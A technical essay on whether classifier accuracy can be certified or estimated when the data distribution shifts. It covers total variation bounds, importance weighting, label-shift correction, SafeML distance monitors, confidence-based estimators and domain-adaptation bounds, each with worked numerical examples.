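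The guarantee is this loose because it also has to hold for a classifier that gets every day photograph right and every night photograph wrong. Such a classifier's accuracy would fall the full 40 points, from 90% to 50%. The real classifier is only 28 points less accurate on night photographs than on day photographs.

Total variation also does not measure how close the new inputs are to the old ones. If every old parcel weighs 0.49 kg and every new one weighs 0.51 kg, the two populations have no weight in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the guaranteed accuracy is 0%. A new camera that changes every image slightly could have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason.

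Squared error has no such bound. Suppose a model misses the price of every house by 10,000 euros. In thousands of euros, its mean squared error is 100. In the new population, 1% of the houses are castles, whose prices the model misses by a million euros. The total variation distance between the two populations is only 0.01, but the mean squared error rises to 10,099. If the model misses the castles by ten million euros, it rises to about a million, so even a tiny nonzero distance does not limit the increase. If the squared error can never exceed B, its mean changes by at most B times the distance, but for house prices B would have to be enormous.

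### Classes that are not on the list

A regression model can come close to a value that never appeared in its training data. If the most expensive house in the training data cost 900,000 euros, the model may predict 930,000 for a house worth 950,000, and the Lipschitz bound limits the error if the house resembles those in the data. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. If its labels are car, truck and bicycle, any label it gives an electric scooter is wrong. A prediction set, which gives several labels instead of one, can't include the right label either, because it draws from the same list.

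Total variation handles this case well. Suppose that 3% of the new images show scooters and the rest come from P. The total variation distance is then 0.03, so a classifier with 95.2% accuracy on P is guaranteed at least 92.2%. Its actual accuracy is 0.97 × 95.2% = 92.3%. The Wasserstein distance that Kumar and colleagues use is infinite here, because no image in P has the label "scooter". It is also infinite when known classes merely become more or less common, because some probability has to move from one label to another, and the distance between different labels is infinite. This happens in the flu example, where the share of infected patients rises from 10% to 30%. The total variation distance there is 0.2, which guarantees an accuracy of 75.3%; the actual accuracy was 91.9%.

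### Treating one task as the other

Guarantees for classification apply to regression once a tolerance is fixed. If a prediction counts as correct when it is within, say, 50,000 euros of the true price, and as wrong otherwise, the model has an accuracy. If it is within the tolerance for 950 of 1,000 test houses, the exact binomial method certifies an accuracy of at least 93.7% on P, and the accuracy on a population with 1% castles is still at least 92.7%. The theory of Kumar and colleagues also covers this case, because it applies to any measure of success between 0 and 1.

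The drawback of the reduction is that the size of an error no longer counts. The figure of 92.7% is the same whether the model's predictions for the castles are off by 60,000 euros or by ten million. The tolerance also creates a jump, since a prediction that is off by 49,999 euros counts as correct and one that is off by 50,001 counts as wrong. The Wasserstein bound for smooth losses therefore no longer applies to the new measure. A Lipschitz bound on the error itself remains useful. In the example from Knuth and colleagues, where the error is at most 0.186 everywhere in the domain, a tolerance of 0.2 gives an accuracy of 100% for every mix of inputs from that domain.

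A guarantee for regression ensures correct labels only for inputs whose scores are far enough from the decision boundary. If the courier knows that the scale is never wrong by more than 0.02 kg, every parcel with a reading below 0.48 kg or above 0.52 kg has the right label. The courier can count these parcels at a new depot without knowing any correct labels, and their share is a lower bound on accuracy there. In the example where accuracy fell to 0%, every reading was 0.49 kg, so this bound would also have been 0%. Few classifiers allow this, because it requires a known limit on how far the score can be from the quantity that decides the label. Nobody has such a limit for the score that an image network gives to "truck".

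## Which assumptions make accuracy knowable without new labels?

A developer can usually collect plenty of inputs from the target distribution Q, because the classifier receives them anyway, but labeling them correctly takes time and money. Garg and colleagues proved that the developer cannot determine the classifier's accuracy on Q from these inputs without an assumption about how the data have changed.

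### Same inputs, opposite labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, describe a pair of cases that shows how large the uncertainty can be. In a version with numbers filled in, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 belong to class 0, and all others to class 1. A classifier that predicts class 1 below 0.7 and class 0 above it is right 90% of the time, and no other single threshold does better.

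Suppose that every input under Q lies between 0.9 and 1, so the classifier always predicts 0. Its accuracy is 0% if the correct label there is still 1, and 100% if the correct label has changed to 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these data must give the same estimate for both. In at least one case, that estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

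Covariate shift would rule out the second case, since it keeps the label of each input the same. But Ben-David and colleagues show that it doesn't always remove the ambiguity. Suppose the source contains only odd numbers, all of class 0, and the target contains only even numbers. No input occurs in both populations, so covariate shift holds whatever labels the even numbers have. They could all be class 0 or all class 1, and any classifier's error rates under these two possibilities add up to 100%. The paper's theorems are about methods that learn a new classifier from such data. For every method, some choice of target labels gives it an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

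According to Garg and colleagues, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be known if and only if the assumption, together with P and the target inputs, leaves only one possible value for the probability of each label given each input. Suppose that two sets of label probabilities remain possible in a two-class problem. Wherever the two sets disagree, a classifier could pick the label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. Its error would then be higher under the first set, and the inputs do not reveal which set is true. A weaker assumption may be enough for one particular classifier, because its accuracy is a single average. A developer who makes no assumption has to collect labels from Q.

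### Reweighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, a labelled source example is as informative about its input as a labelled target example would be. The source examples merely occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each example the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x under P and Q, that is, how common it is in each population. The accuracy under Q is the average over P of w(x) times 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

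In the road example, a typical test set of 1,000 images has 900 day images, of which the classifier gets 882 right, and 100 night images, of which it gets 70 right. At the customer's site half of the images are night images, and images of each kind look the same as before. Each day image therefore gets the weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and each night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted accuracy is

(882 × 0.556 + 70 × 5) / 1,000 = 84%,

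which is the true accuracy at the site. The developers needed no labels from there, only the share of night images.

The price is a loss of precision, because 100 night images now make up half of the evidence. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is 360 here. The 1,000 images count as about 360 images from the customer's site would. This is a rule of thumb that ignores where the errors are. In this example the heavily weighted images are also the ones the classifier often gets wrong, so the standard error is 2.3 points, about what 250 images from the site would give. If only 1% of the test images had been night images, their weight would be 50 and the effective sample size about 40.

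Using the exact binomial method, with half of the 5% failure chance assigned to each kind of image, the developers can still certify accuracy of at least 96.9% on day images and at least 60% on night images. The customer's images are half day and half night, so the floor at that site is about 78%. The total variation bound gave only 53.7% for the same shift, so using separate results for day and night raises the floor by almost 25 points. The same weights can also adjust prediction sets.

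Unlabelled data can recover some of the precision. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, start from an estimate based on true labels, for example of the share of positives that a classifier finds. They use a prediction model to guess labels, compute the same measure from the guesses once on all inputs and once on the labelled ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the original estimate. If the inputs all come from one population, a suitable multiple ensures that the variance in large samples is never higher than with the labelled data alone, even if the guesses are poor. They also extend the method to covariate shift.

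### Missing inputs and estimated weights

Importance weighting fails if the target contains kinds of input that the source lacks. Suppose the developers had photographed only by day. The weight of a night image would then be 0.5 divided by zero, but the test set has no night images, so the calculation never includes this division. Software that rescales the weights to an average of 1 would report an accuracy of 98%, while the true accuracy is 84%. Without rescaling, the weights would average 0.5, a sign that half of the target population is missing from the test set. The developers could conclude only that the accuracy lies between 49%, if the classifier gets every night image wrong, and 99%, if it gets every one right.

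The weights q(x)/p(x) are usually unknown because nobody can count how often a particular image occurs, so developers have to estimate them. One way is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If it assigns input x a probability s of coming from the target, the estimated weight is s/(1 − s).

Errors in the weights cause errors in the estimated accuracy. Suppose the developers sort images with a tool that recognises only 80% of night images and counts the rest as day images. The tool then counts 8% of the test set as night images, compared with 40% of the images at the customer's site. The estimate becomes 86.4% instead of 84%, because night images make up a larger share of the "day" group at the site than in the test set. In general, if the estimated and the true weights both average 1, the estimate can be off by up to half the average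 absolute error of the weights. A certificate would have to include a limit on this error in the weights.

Developers often cap large weights to reduce the variance. Capping the weights at 3 for the road images raises the effective sample size from 360 to 543 but moves the estimate to 87.5%. The estimate also depends on how the inputs are grouped. In a toy problem where importance weighting could in principle find the exact accuracy, Garg and colleagues found it highly sensitive to the number of groups and the boundaries between them.

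With rich inputs such as images, hardly any input occurs twice, so we cannot estimate the ratio for each input separately from a sample. Ben-David and Urner prove a related limit in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. The number of examples needed to learn a new classifier grows without bound as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. Most of these examples can be unlabelled.

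### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the classifier still gets the same share of each class right, so only the new class frequencies are unknown. We can estimate them from the classifier's predictions on the new data.

Take a classifier that flags 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. If π is the share of patients with pneumonia at a new hospital, the share that the classifier flags there is

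0.9π + 0.2(1 − π).

Suppose it flags 55%. Solving for π gives 50%, and the accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%.

For more than two classes, the calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to inputs of each class. Multiplying this matrix by the class shares gives the shares of the predicted labels, so multiplying the predicted shares by the matrix's inverse gives the class shares. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that this estimate approaches the true class shares as the samples grow. This holds even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) notes that one can compute the matrix from either the labels the classifier chooses or the probabilities it gives them.

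With two classes, the matrix has an inverse if the classifier flags the two groups at different rates. The closer the rates are, the more the inversion magnifies sampling noise. In the pneumonia example, a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share moves π by 1/0.7 = 1.4 points. If the rates were 55% and 50%, the same error would move π by 20 points.

Accuracy is less sensitive than π here. Under label shift, it is a weighted average of 90% and 80%, so it can't be lower than 80% at any hospital. A developer who can justify assuming label shift knows this minimum before seeing any data from the new site. A certificate must use lower confidence bounds on the two rates instead of their observed values.

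The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates the class shares iteratively. It starts with the source share, say 30% with pneumonia, and uses it to calculate each new patient's chance of having the disease. The average of these chances becomes the new share, and the calculation repeats. If the only information about each patient is whether the classifier flagged them, the estimate rises from 30% to 38.5%, then to 43.9%, and approaches 50%. Tasche shows that no step worsens the fit to the observed inputs.

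### Three explanations for one observation

At the original hospital, where 30% of patients had pneumonia, the classifier was 83% accurate and flagged 41% of patients. At least three changes could explain why it now flags 55%.

| What changed | Share with pneumonia | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients became more common, with the same chance of pneumonia as before (covariate shift) | 38.5% | 78.9% |
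| Pneumonia became more common (label shift) | 50% | 85% |
| A new scanner doubled the false-alarm rate to 40% | 30% | 69% |

For the covariate-shift row, the weights are 0.55/0.41 for flagged patients and 0.45/0.59 for the others. This assumes that the mix of patients within each group has not changed. Someone who assumes label shift when the scanner caused the change will report that accuracy has risen by two points, when it has fallen by 14.

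*Factorizable joint shift* is an assumption that covers both covariate shift and label shift. It requires the ratio of the target density to the source density, for an input x with label y, to be a product h(x)·g(y). It reduces to covariate shift when g is constant and to label shift when h is constant. The researchers who introduced the assumption also proposed a method for estimating both factors from unlabelled target data, which seemed to let users avoid choosing between covariate shift and label shift.

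*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) proves that the target inputs do not determine the factors of a factorizable joint shift without a further assumption. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that this kind of shift preserves the ratios between the class densities only up to multiplicative constants, and that the user has to choose additional constants if the new class shares are unknown.

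The pneumonia example has one such constant. At the original hospital, the odds of pneumonia were 36 times as high for flagged patients as for the others. Factorizable joint shift preserves this factor of 36 but lets both odds rise or fall together. With 55% of patients flagged, the accuracy could then be anything from just above 45% to about 86%. The 69% in the table happens to lie in this range, even though the scanner reduces the factor to 13.5, which breaks the assumption.

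Tasche's *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* narrows the possibilities by requiring that h not change the class shares set by g. In the pneumonia example, if the only input is whether a patient is flagged, this leaves the label-shift answer of 85%. With more detailed inputs, the EM algorithm estimates the best-fitting label shift and a covariate shift accounts for the remaining difference, though an exact fit is not always possible. The constraint makes the calculation feasible, but the unlabelled data provide no evidence that the constraint holds.

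### Faults in the data pipeline

The inputs may also change because software records them wrongly. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues use the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls when people listen less, and more of them then leave. It also falls when a program fails to match users with their listening records and enters zeros, but those users are no more likely to leave than before.

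The team simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections and ranges from 0 to 1. When listening habits changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that the score had not changed. When the matching failed for half of the users, importance weighting was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. Optimal transport instead pairs new inputs with similar old ones and keeps the old labels. It did better than assuming no change when the matching failed, with an error of 0.05, but worse when habits changed, with an error of 0.41. When both changes occurred together, each method did worse than assuming no change.

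Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old data whose labels are known:

1. Read from the system's logs which fault has occurred and how often, for example that the match failed for half of the users.
2. Introduce the same fault at the same rate into the old data.
3. Weight the old data to match the new population, using only variables that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

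The tests covered twelve public benchmark datasets and three cases with data collected over time. When the benchmark data had missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.4 points when assuming no change, 2.6 with importance weighting and 1.7 with the combined method. In the subscriber case, the figures were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0. But for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values, assuming no change gave the smallest error.

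The faults in these tests were artificial, and in the main experiments the method received correct information about which ones had occurred. When four faults occurred at once, the method's error grew with the number that went unidentified. Step 3 also assumes its own form of covariate shift, in which nothing else about the population has changed among people with the same values of the unaffected variables. In a twelve-week simulation, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled for reasons the team could not establish. The method gives estimates without a stated confidence level.

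### Can unlabelled data test the assumption?

Unlabelled data cannot refute covariate shift if every target input also occurs in the source. Tasche constructs a population that satisfies covariate shift by combining the new mix of inputs with the source's label probabilities for each input, and this works for any such mix. At most, the data can show that some target inputs do not occur in the source.

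Data can show that the label shift assumption is false. Under label shift, the flagged share in the pneumonia example has to lie between 20% and 90%. If the classifier flagged 15% of a large number of patients, π would have to be negative, so label shift could not hold.

The classifier's scores allow a finer test. Suppose it sorts flagged patients into "possible" and "probable". It scores 30% of all patients with pneumonia as possible and 60% as probable, compared with 15% and 5% of those without it. At a π of 50%, label shift predicts that 22.5% of all patients will be scored possible and 32.5% probable. If the new scanner's extra false alarms are all "possible", the hospital sees 33.5% and 21.5% instead, and no value of π produces these shares. But if the new scanner led the classifier to score about 19% of patients without pneumonia as possible and 21% as probable, the shares would match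 those predicted by label shift. The accuracy would still be 69%, and no amount of unlabelled data of this kind would be enough to detect the mistake.

Lipton and colleagues also offer a statistical test, but it assumes label shift and checks only whether the class shares have changed.

Knowledge from outside the data can help in choosing between the assumptions. Tasche cites a causal rule from the researcher Amos Storkey. If the inputs cause the label, covariate shift is the more suitable assumption. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, label shift is more suitable. The rule doesn't rule out other changes, such as a new scanner. How the source sample was collected is stronger evidence. If developers deliberately collected few night photographs, and chose them without regard to their labels, they have good reason to assume covariate shift between their sample and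 the full population of photographs.

Knowing roughly how common each class is can also expose a false assumption. In the London trial of Google's mammography system, the recall rate at one service reached 11.3%, while the false-alarm rate on the old records had been about 6%. Label shift could explain the difference only if at least 5.6% of the women had cancer, but screening found it in fewer than 1%.

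## Do distance and confidence scores reveal accuracy?

Developers who cannot justify assuming covariate shift or label shift often fall back on scores that don't require them to choose either assumption. Some scores measure how far the new inputs are from the training data, and others use the classifier's confidence in its labels. Garg and colleagues proved that no score works for every shift, but one could still work for the shifts that occur in practice.

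### How SafeML works

SafeML compares data one feature at a time. A feature is a single measured property of an input, such as the brightness of a photograph. For each feature, the method uses the empirical cumulative distribution function, a curve that shows what share of the data lies at or below each value. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, describe the procedure:

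1. Train the classifier on labelled data that the developers trust, and check its accuracy.
2. Store the curve of every feature for each class.
3. In use, collect unlabelled inputs in a buffer until there are enough to compare.
4. Sort these inputs into classes by the labels the classifier gives them, and compute the same curves.
5. Measure the distance between each new curve and the stored one.
6. Trust the classifier if the distance is below a threshold. If it is slightly above, collect more data, and if it is far above, call a human operator or switch to another system.

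The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two curves. For a single feature, the Wasserstein distance is the area between them. Suppose all night photographs have a brightness below 0.3, all day photographs are brighter, and the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%. At a brightness of 0.3, the stored curve is at 0.1 and the new one is at 0.5, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.4. The *SafeML* paper uses this distance as an approximate error rate, which would put the accuracy at 60%, but in the road example the accuracy after the same shift was 84%.

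### The results of 2020

Aslansefat and colleagues first tried the method on small artificial datasets with two features and two classes. In the XOR dataset, the inputs form four squares, as on a chessboard, with diagonally opposite squares in the same class. The table compares the true accuracy of five classifiers, averaged over ten test runs, with the estimates from four distances. All figures are percentages.

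| Classifier | True accuracy | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein | Anderson-Darling | Wasserstein-Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 59.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 98.6 |
| Decision tree | 99.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.7 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Support vector machine | 98.8 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Random forest | 99.8 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

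Linear discriminant analysis separates classes with a straight line, which cannot separate this pattern. In its worst run it was right 50.8% of the time, about chance. The estimates from all four distances were at least 16 points too high. They still ranked it last, though the combined measure in the last column placed it only about one point below the others. Always guessing 99% would have come within a point of the true accuracy of each of the four good classifiers, so the estimates for those classifiers are less impressive than they look.

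On another dataset, in which the classes form circles, the estimates from five distances were again far off for the same linear method, missing its worst accuracy by 25 to 50 points. They were within 4.4 points for nearest neighbours, the support vector machine and the random forest.

The data had not changed in these experiments, because the team held back part of each dataset for the comparison. Apart from chance, the distances could come only from step 4, where a classifier that puts many inputs into the wrong classes can alter the curves. The paper's larger test, on simulated network traffic that included attacks, also split the same recordings at random. It reports correlations between the distances and the type of traffic, which do not show how closely distance follows accuracy. *SafeML* describes the study as still in its early stages.

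### From class overlap to accuracy

The paper's mathematical argument begins with a sound textbook bound. If two classes are equally common and their inputs have densities p₁ and p₂, the error of the best possible classifier is at most

½ ∫ √( p₁(x) p₂(x) ) dx.

The integral measures how much the classes overlap. It is 1 if their inputs have the same distribution and 0 if they have no inputs in common. For two normal distributions whose means are four standard deviations apart, it is 0.135, so the bound is 6.8%. The true minimum error rate is 2.3%.

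*SafeML* then replaces the two classes with a single class at two times, during training and in use. Overlap is now a good sign, because it means the class still looks the same. But if nothing has changed, the integral is 1 and the formula gives an error of 50%. This probably explains why the Bhattacharyya distance, the measure that uses this formula, gave about 50% for all four good classifiers on the XOR data. The proof of the original bound covers only a choice between two classes, not a comparison of one class with itself.

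The step to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has the same problem. One equation gives the error as one minus the gap between the two classes' curves (the correct expression is half of that), so a wider gap means fewer errors. The next equation gives the error as approximately equal to the gap, which reverses the relationship. The reversal makes sense only if the second gap is between old and new data of the same class, and the paper does not derive an error rate for that case.

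The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance measures changes only in the probabilities of events such as "brightness is at most 0.3", so it is never larger than the total variation distance, which covers all events. A large Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance therefore proves that the data have changed, but they may have changed even when it is small.

Suppose that in every class, half of the developers' photographs show wet roads by day and half show dry roads at night. At a new site, half of the photographs show dry roads by day and half show wet roads at night. Half are still taken at night and half still show wet roads, so every distance computed on a single feature is zero, even though the developers tested neither of the new site's combinations.

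Errors can cancel out in the same way. In an exact XOR pattern, each feature has the same distribution in both classes. A classifier that mislabeled every input would swap the two classes and leave all the curves unchanged. Its accuracy would be 0%, but SafeML would report a distance of zero and hence an accuracy of 100%.

### Traffic signs and thresholds

In 2021 Aslansefat and colleagues applied SafeML to photographs of German traffic signs. According to Farhad and colleagues, Aslansefat's group compared misclassified signs with random training images and added a bootstrap test, which estimates how often a distance as large as the one measured would occur by chance.

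Farhad and colleagues used the same photographs to study thresholds. Their network got 99.73% of the signs right, leaving too few errors to analyse, so they excluded one type of sign, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. They measured distances on features from the network's last layer, which can combine many pixels, and found that a threshold could completely separate the misclassified signs from the others. But most of the misclassified signs were of the excluded type, so the result mainly shows that the method can detect a new kind of sign. The team also needed the correct labels to form the two groups. In use, a buffer of 120 signs at 97.5% accuracy would mix about three errors with 117 correct answers.

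They tested complete buffers in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a safe, a moderate and a dangerous driver profile. A power analysis, which calculates how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, gave a minimum of 91 inputs. They used 120, or four seconds of driving. They first set the threshold to the distance between the training data and the inputs the classifier had misclassified in testing, then raised it in small steps to reduce false alarms.

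An alarm counted as correct if every label in the buffer was wrong, and as false if 80% were right. With the moderate profile, the team found a suitable threshold for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov, which the 2020 paper had judged the most effective overall. With the dangerous profile, the balance of correct and false alarms was "exceptionally worse". The test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 84%, because it compared only buffers with every label wrong and buffers with 80% right.

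### Later extensions

A threshold gives only a yes or a no. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a curve that converts distance into expected error. They artificially corrupted images of traffic signs, assembled batches with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and fitted a quadratic curve to the results. The curve can be trusted on the road only if real changes affect distance and error in the same proportion as the artificial ones did. A new power analysis that made no assumption about the shape of the distributions raised the number of inputs needed for the driving data from 120 to 140.

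*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* describes a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles that combines SafeML's result for each traffic sign with speed, distance and sensor quality. SafeML tests the image's red, green and blue values separately. By the paper's formula, it flags the sign if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less, and the convoy then falls back on adaptive cruise control. Three tests at this level could flag up to 3% of ordinary signs. A p-value also measures how unusual the image is, not the chance that its label is wrong.

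Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Q-SafeML*, adapted the idea to classifiers for quantum computers, which they ran on a simulator. Their version measures the distance between correct and incorrect predictions, so it needs correct labels. Across four datasets, the correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.54 for the best measure and 0.48 for the second best. Dunn and colleagues note that neither is statistically significant. With only four datasets, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

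### Equal distances, opposite effects

Even an exact measurement of distance would not settle the accuracy. Take the road classifier again, which is right on 98% of day images and 70% of night images, and suppose that the developers tested it on an even mix. Its accuracy there is 84%. At one new site only 10% of the photographs are taken at night, and the accuracy rises to 95.2%. At another site 90% are taken at night, and the accuracy is

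0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 70% = 72.8%.

The total variation distance from the developers' mix is 0.4 at both sites, and so is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for brightness. Any formula that estimates accuracy from these distances must give both sites the same estimate, so it will be wrong by at least 11.2 percentage points at one of them. The total variation bound avoids this error only because it is wide enough to allow any accuracy from 44% to 100%.

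Some changes in the inputs, such as a new watermark in a corner that the classifier ignores, don't reduce accuracy. Under concept shift, accuracy can fall even when the inputs stay the same.

### Estimates from confidence

Scores that use the classifier's own output can distinguish the two sites. A classifier usually computes a probability for each class and chooses the class with the highest probability, which is called its confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for several estimators that use the classifier's output.

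The average confidence method estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence on the new inputs. This works if the classifier is calibrated on those inputs, meaning, for example, that it is right on 70% of the inputs to which it gives 70% confidence. Suppose the road classifier's mean confidence and accuracy are both 98% on day images, but on night images its mean confidence is 85% and its accuracy is only 70%. At the site with 90% night images, the method estimates an accuracy of 86.3%, which is 13.5 points above the true accuracy of 72.8%.

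Difference of confidences corrects for the gap observed on labelled source data. It takes the known accuracy there and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

84% − (91.5% − 86.3%) = 78.8%.

The estimate is now 6 points too high. At the site with 10% night images, the same correction gives 89.2%, which is 6 points too low. The method assumes that confidence and accuracy change by the same amount, but between day and night, accuracy changes by 28 points and confidence by only 13.

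Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates the error on new data as the share of inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold, rather than using the confidence values directly. It sets the threshold so that the share of labelled source inputs below it equals the source error rate, which is 16% here. If 2% of day images and 30% of night images fall below the threshold, the estimate is exact at every site. But a threshold with 8% of day images and 24% of night images below it also gives 16% on the even mix, and it would put accuracy at the darker site at 77.6% instead of 72.8%. This error is possible because the source data fix only the total share below the threshold, and the inputs below it need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

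### Transport and agreement

All three estimators can fail if the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose a radar detector was trained on data in which half of the echoes came from targets and half from clutter, such as waves. In rough seas it labels 90% of the echoes as clutter and 10% as targets, always with a confidence of 95%. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 5%. But if half of the echoes still come from targets, the detector must be mistaking at least 40 targets for clutter in every 100 echoes.

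Optimal transport takes this into account. It matches the detector's outputs to labels in the proportions of the training data, as cheaply as possible. Matching an output to the label it favours costs 0.05, and matching it to the other label costs 0.95. Here 60% of the outputs get the label they favour and 40% have to take the other, so the estimated error is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 41%.

Zang and colleagues prove that this estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence, which matches every output to its highest-scoring label. They also prove that, when the true class shares are known, the mismatch between them and the predicted shares is a lower bound on the error. The bound can show that a classifier is inaccurate, but it can't certify that one is accurate, because a classifier can predict the right number of targets and still label the wrong echoes as targets.

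Optimal transport relies on the class shares staying the same. If targets really have fallen to 10% of the echoes and the detector has found every one, its outputs are the same as before, so the estimated error is still 41%, even though the true error is zero.

Another approach is to train a second model on the same data from a different random start and use the share of inputs on which the two models disagree as the error estimate. This method misses the mistakes that both models make. Suppose two detectors label each echo as target or clutter. If each is wrong on 30% of the echoes, and both are wrong on 25%, they disagree on only 10%. Zang and colleagues warn that models with the same training data and design are likely to share mistakes when the data change.

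### How large the errors are

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimators on 18 image test sets that differed from the training data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error, in percentage points, for all 18 sets and for three of them: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and FMoW (satellite images).

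| Estimator | All 18 sets | MNIST | CIFAR-100, artificially corrupted | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 1.97 | 21.26 | 4.00 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.70 | 1.96 | 21.39 | 3.63 |
| Agreement of two models | 14.87 | 25.05 | 16.94 | 6.04 |
| ATC | 8.45 | 10.27 | 19.48 | 2.60 |
| Optimal transport | 7.65 | 6.04 | 13.73 | 8.02 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 6.72 | 13.81 | 13.66 | 8.76 |
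| FRAP | 6.53 | 12.42 | 11.42 | 3.42 |

FRAP, Li and colleagues' own method, combines the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, and then applies a threshold as ATC does. When the team replaced CLIP's output with random predictions, the average gap rose to 8.10 points, about the same as for ATC.

The errors behind these averages differ widely between datasets. On MNIST, simple average confidence was off by 2 points, while the methods with the best overall averages were off by 12 or more. A developer with no labels from Q can't tell which dataset in the table resembles the new data. The gaps also don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low, but in the comparison published with DIS², a method for bounding error, such estimators often overestimated accuracy.

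In the radar experiments, a different method, optimal transport with a threshold, gave the best estimates. Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings of the sea off Yantai in China, made over three days in varying conditions. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated the error of each on the other 70. To keep the many easy recordings from dominating the result, they grouped the cases by true error and gave each group equal weight. With two classes, average confidence was off by 32.17 points, difference of confidences by 31.45 and ATC by 27.09. Optimal transport was off by 3.76 points, or 2.17 with a threshold. With five classes, ATC was off by 31.82 points and optimal transport by 9.51, or 6.20 with a threshold.

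Conditions here favoured optimal transport. Zang and colleagues assumed that the main change would be in the clutter and that the class shares would stay about the same. That assumption is plausible for a radar whose targets included two fixed buoys, but much less plausible for a hospital during a flu wave.

### Warnings without a guarantee

Defenders of these scores can reply that nobody needs to treat them as guarantees. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad and colleagues call methods like theirs building blocks that "will hardly be the silver bullet". Zang and colleagues want an estimate mainly to decide when to retrain a detector, since unnecessary retraining costs money and can introduce new errors. For such purposes, a score may only need to rank cases correctly. On the XOR data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate for the linear classifier was 18 points too high, but it was also about 16 points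 below the estimates for the other classifiers, enough to single that classifier out for inspection. The scores also require little computation. Average confidence, for example, only averages numbers that the classifier has already computed.

This is a good reason to run such a monitor if a false alarm leads only to a brief check. The monitor will raise false alarms because a distance of 0.4 triggers an alarm whether accuracy has risen to 95.2% or fallen to 72.8%. False alarms also accumulate when the monitor tests one buffer after another, but sequential alarms can control this.

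Missed alarms are harder to justify than false alarms. In the radar tests, average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC were least accurate on the recordings with the highest true error, where they greatly overestimated the detector's accuracy. An operator who retrained only when the estimated accuracy was low would have left some of the worst detectors in service.

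## Can unlabelled data give an upper bound on error?

Estimates based on distance or confidence can be too optimistic, and a developer without labels from the target distribution Q can't tell by how much. An upper bound on the error would be safer, because it can be too low only if its assumptions fail or the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Unlabelled inputs alone do not determine accuracy, so a bound must combine a measurement on those inputs with an assumption about their labels.

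### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known bound of this kind. It refers to a hypothesis class H, which is the set of classifiers under consideration. For a courier, H might contain every rule of the form "label a parcel heavy if it weighs t kg or more". For any classifier h in H,

error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

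The developer can measure the error under P on labelled test data. The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the populations P and Q differ in terms of the outputs of classifiers in H. For any two of these classifiers, we can compare the share of inputs from P on which their outputs differ with the same share for Q. Half the divergence is the largest gap between the two shares for any pair in H, and calculating it requires no labels. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the idea to arbitrary loss functions, including those for regression, and named the result discrepancy distance.

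The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that a single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier in H works well for both populations.

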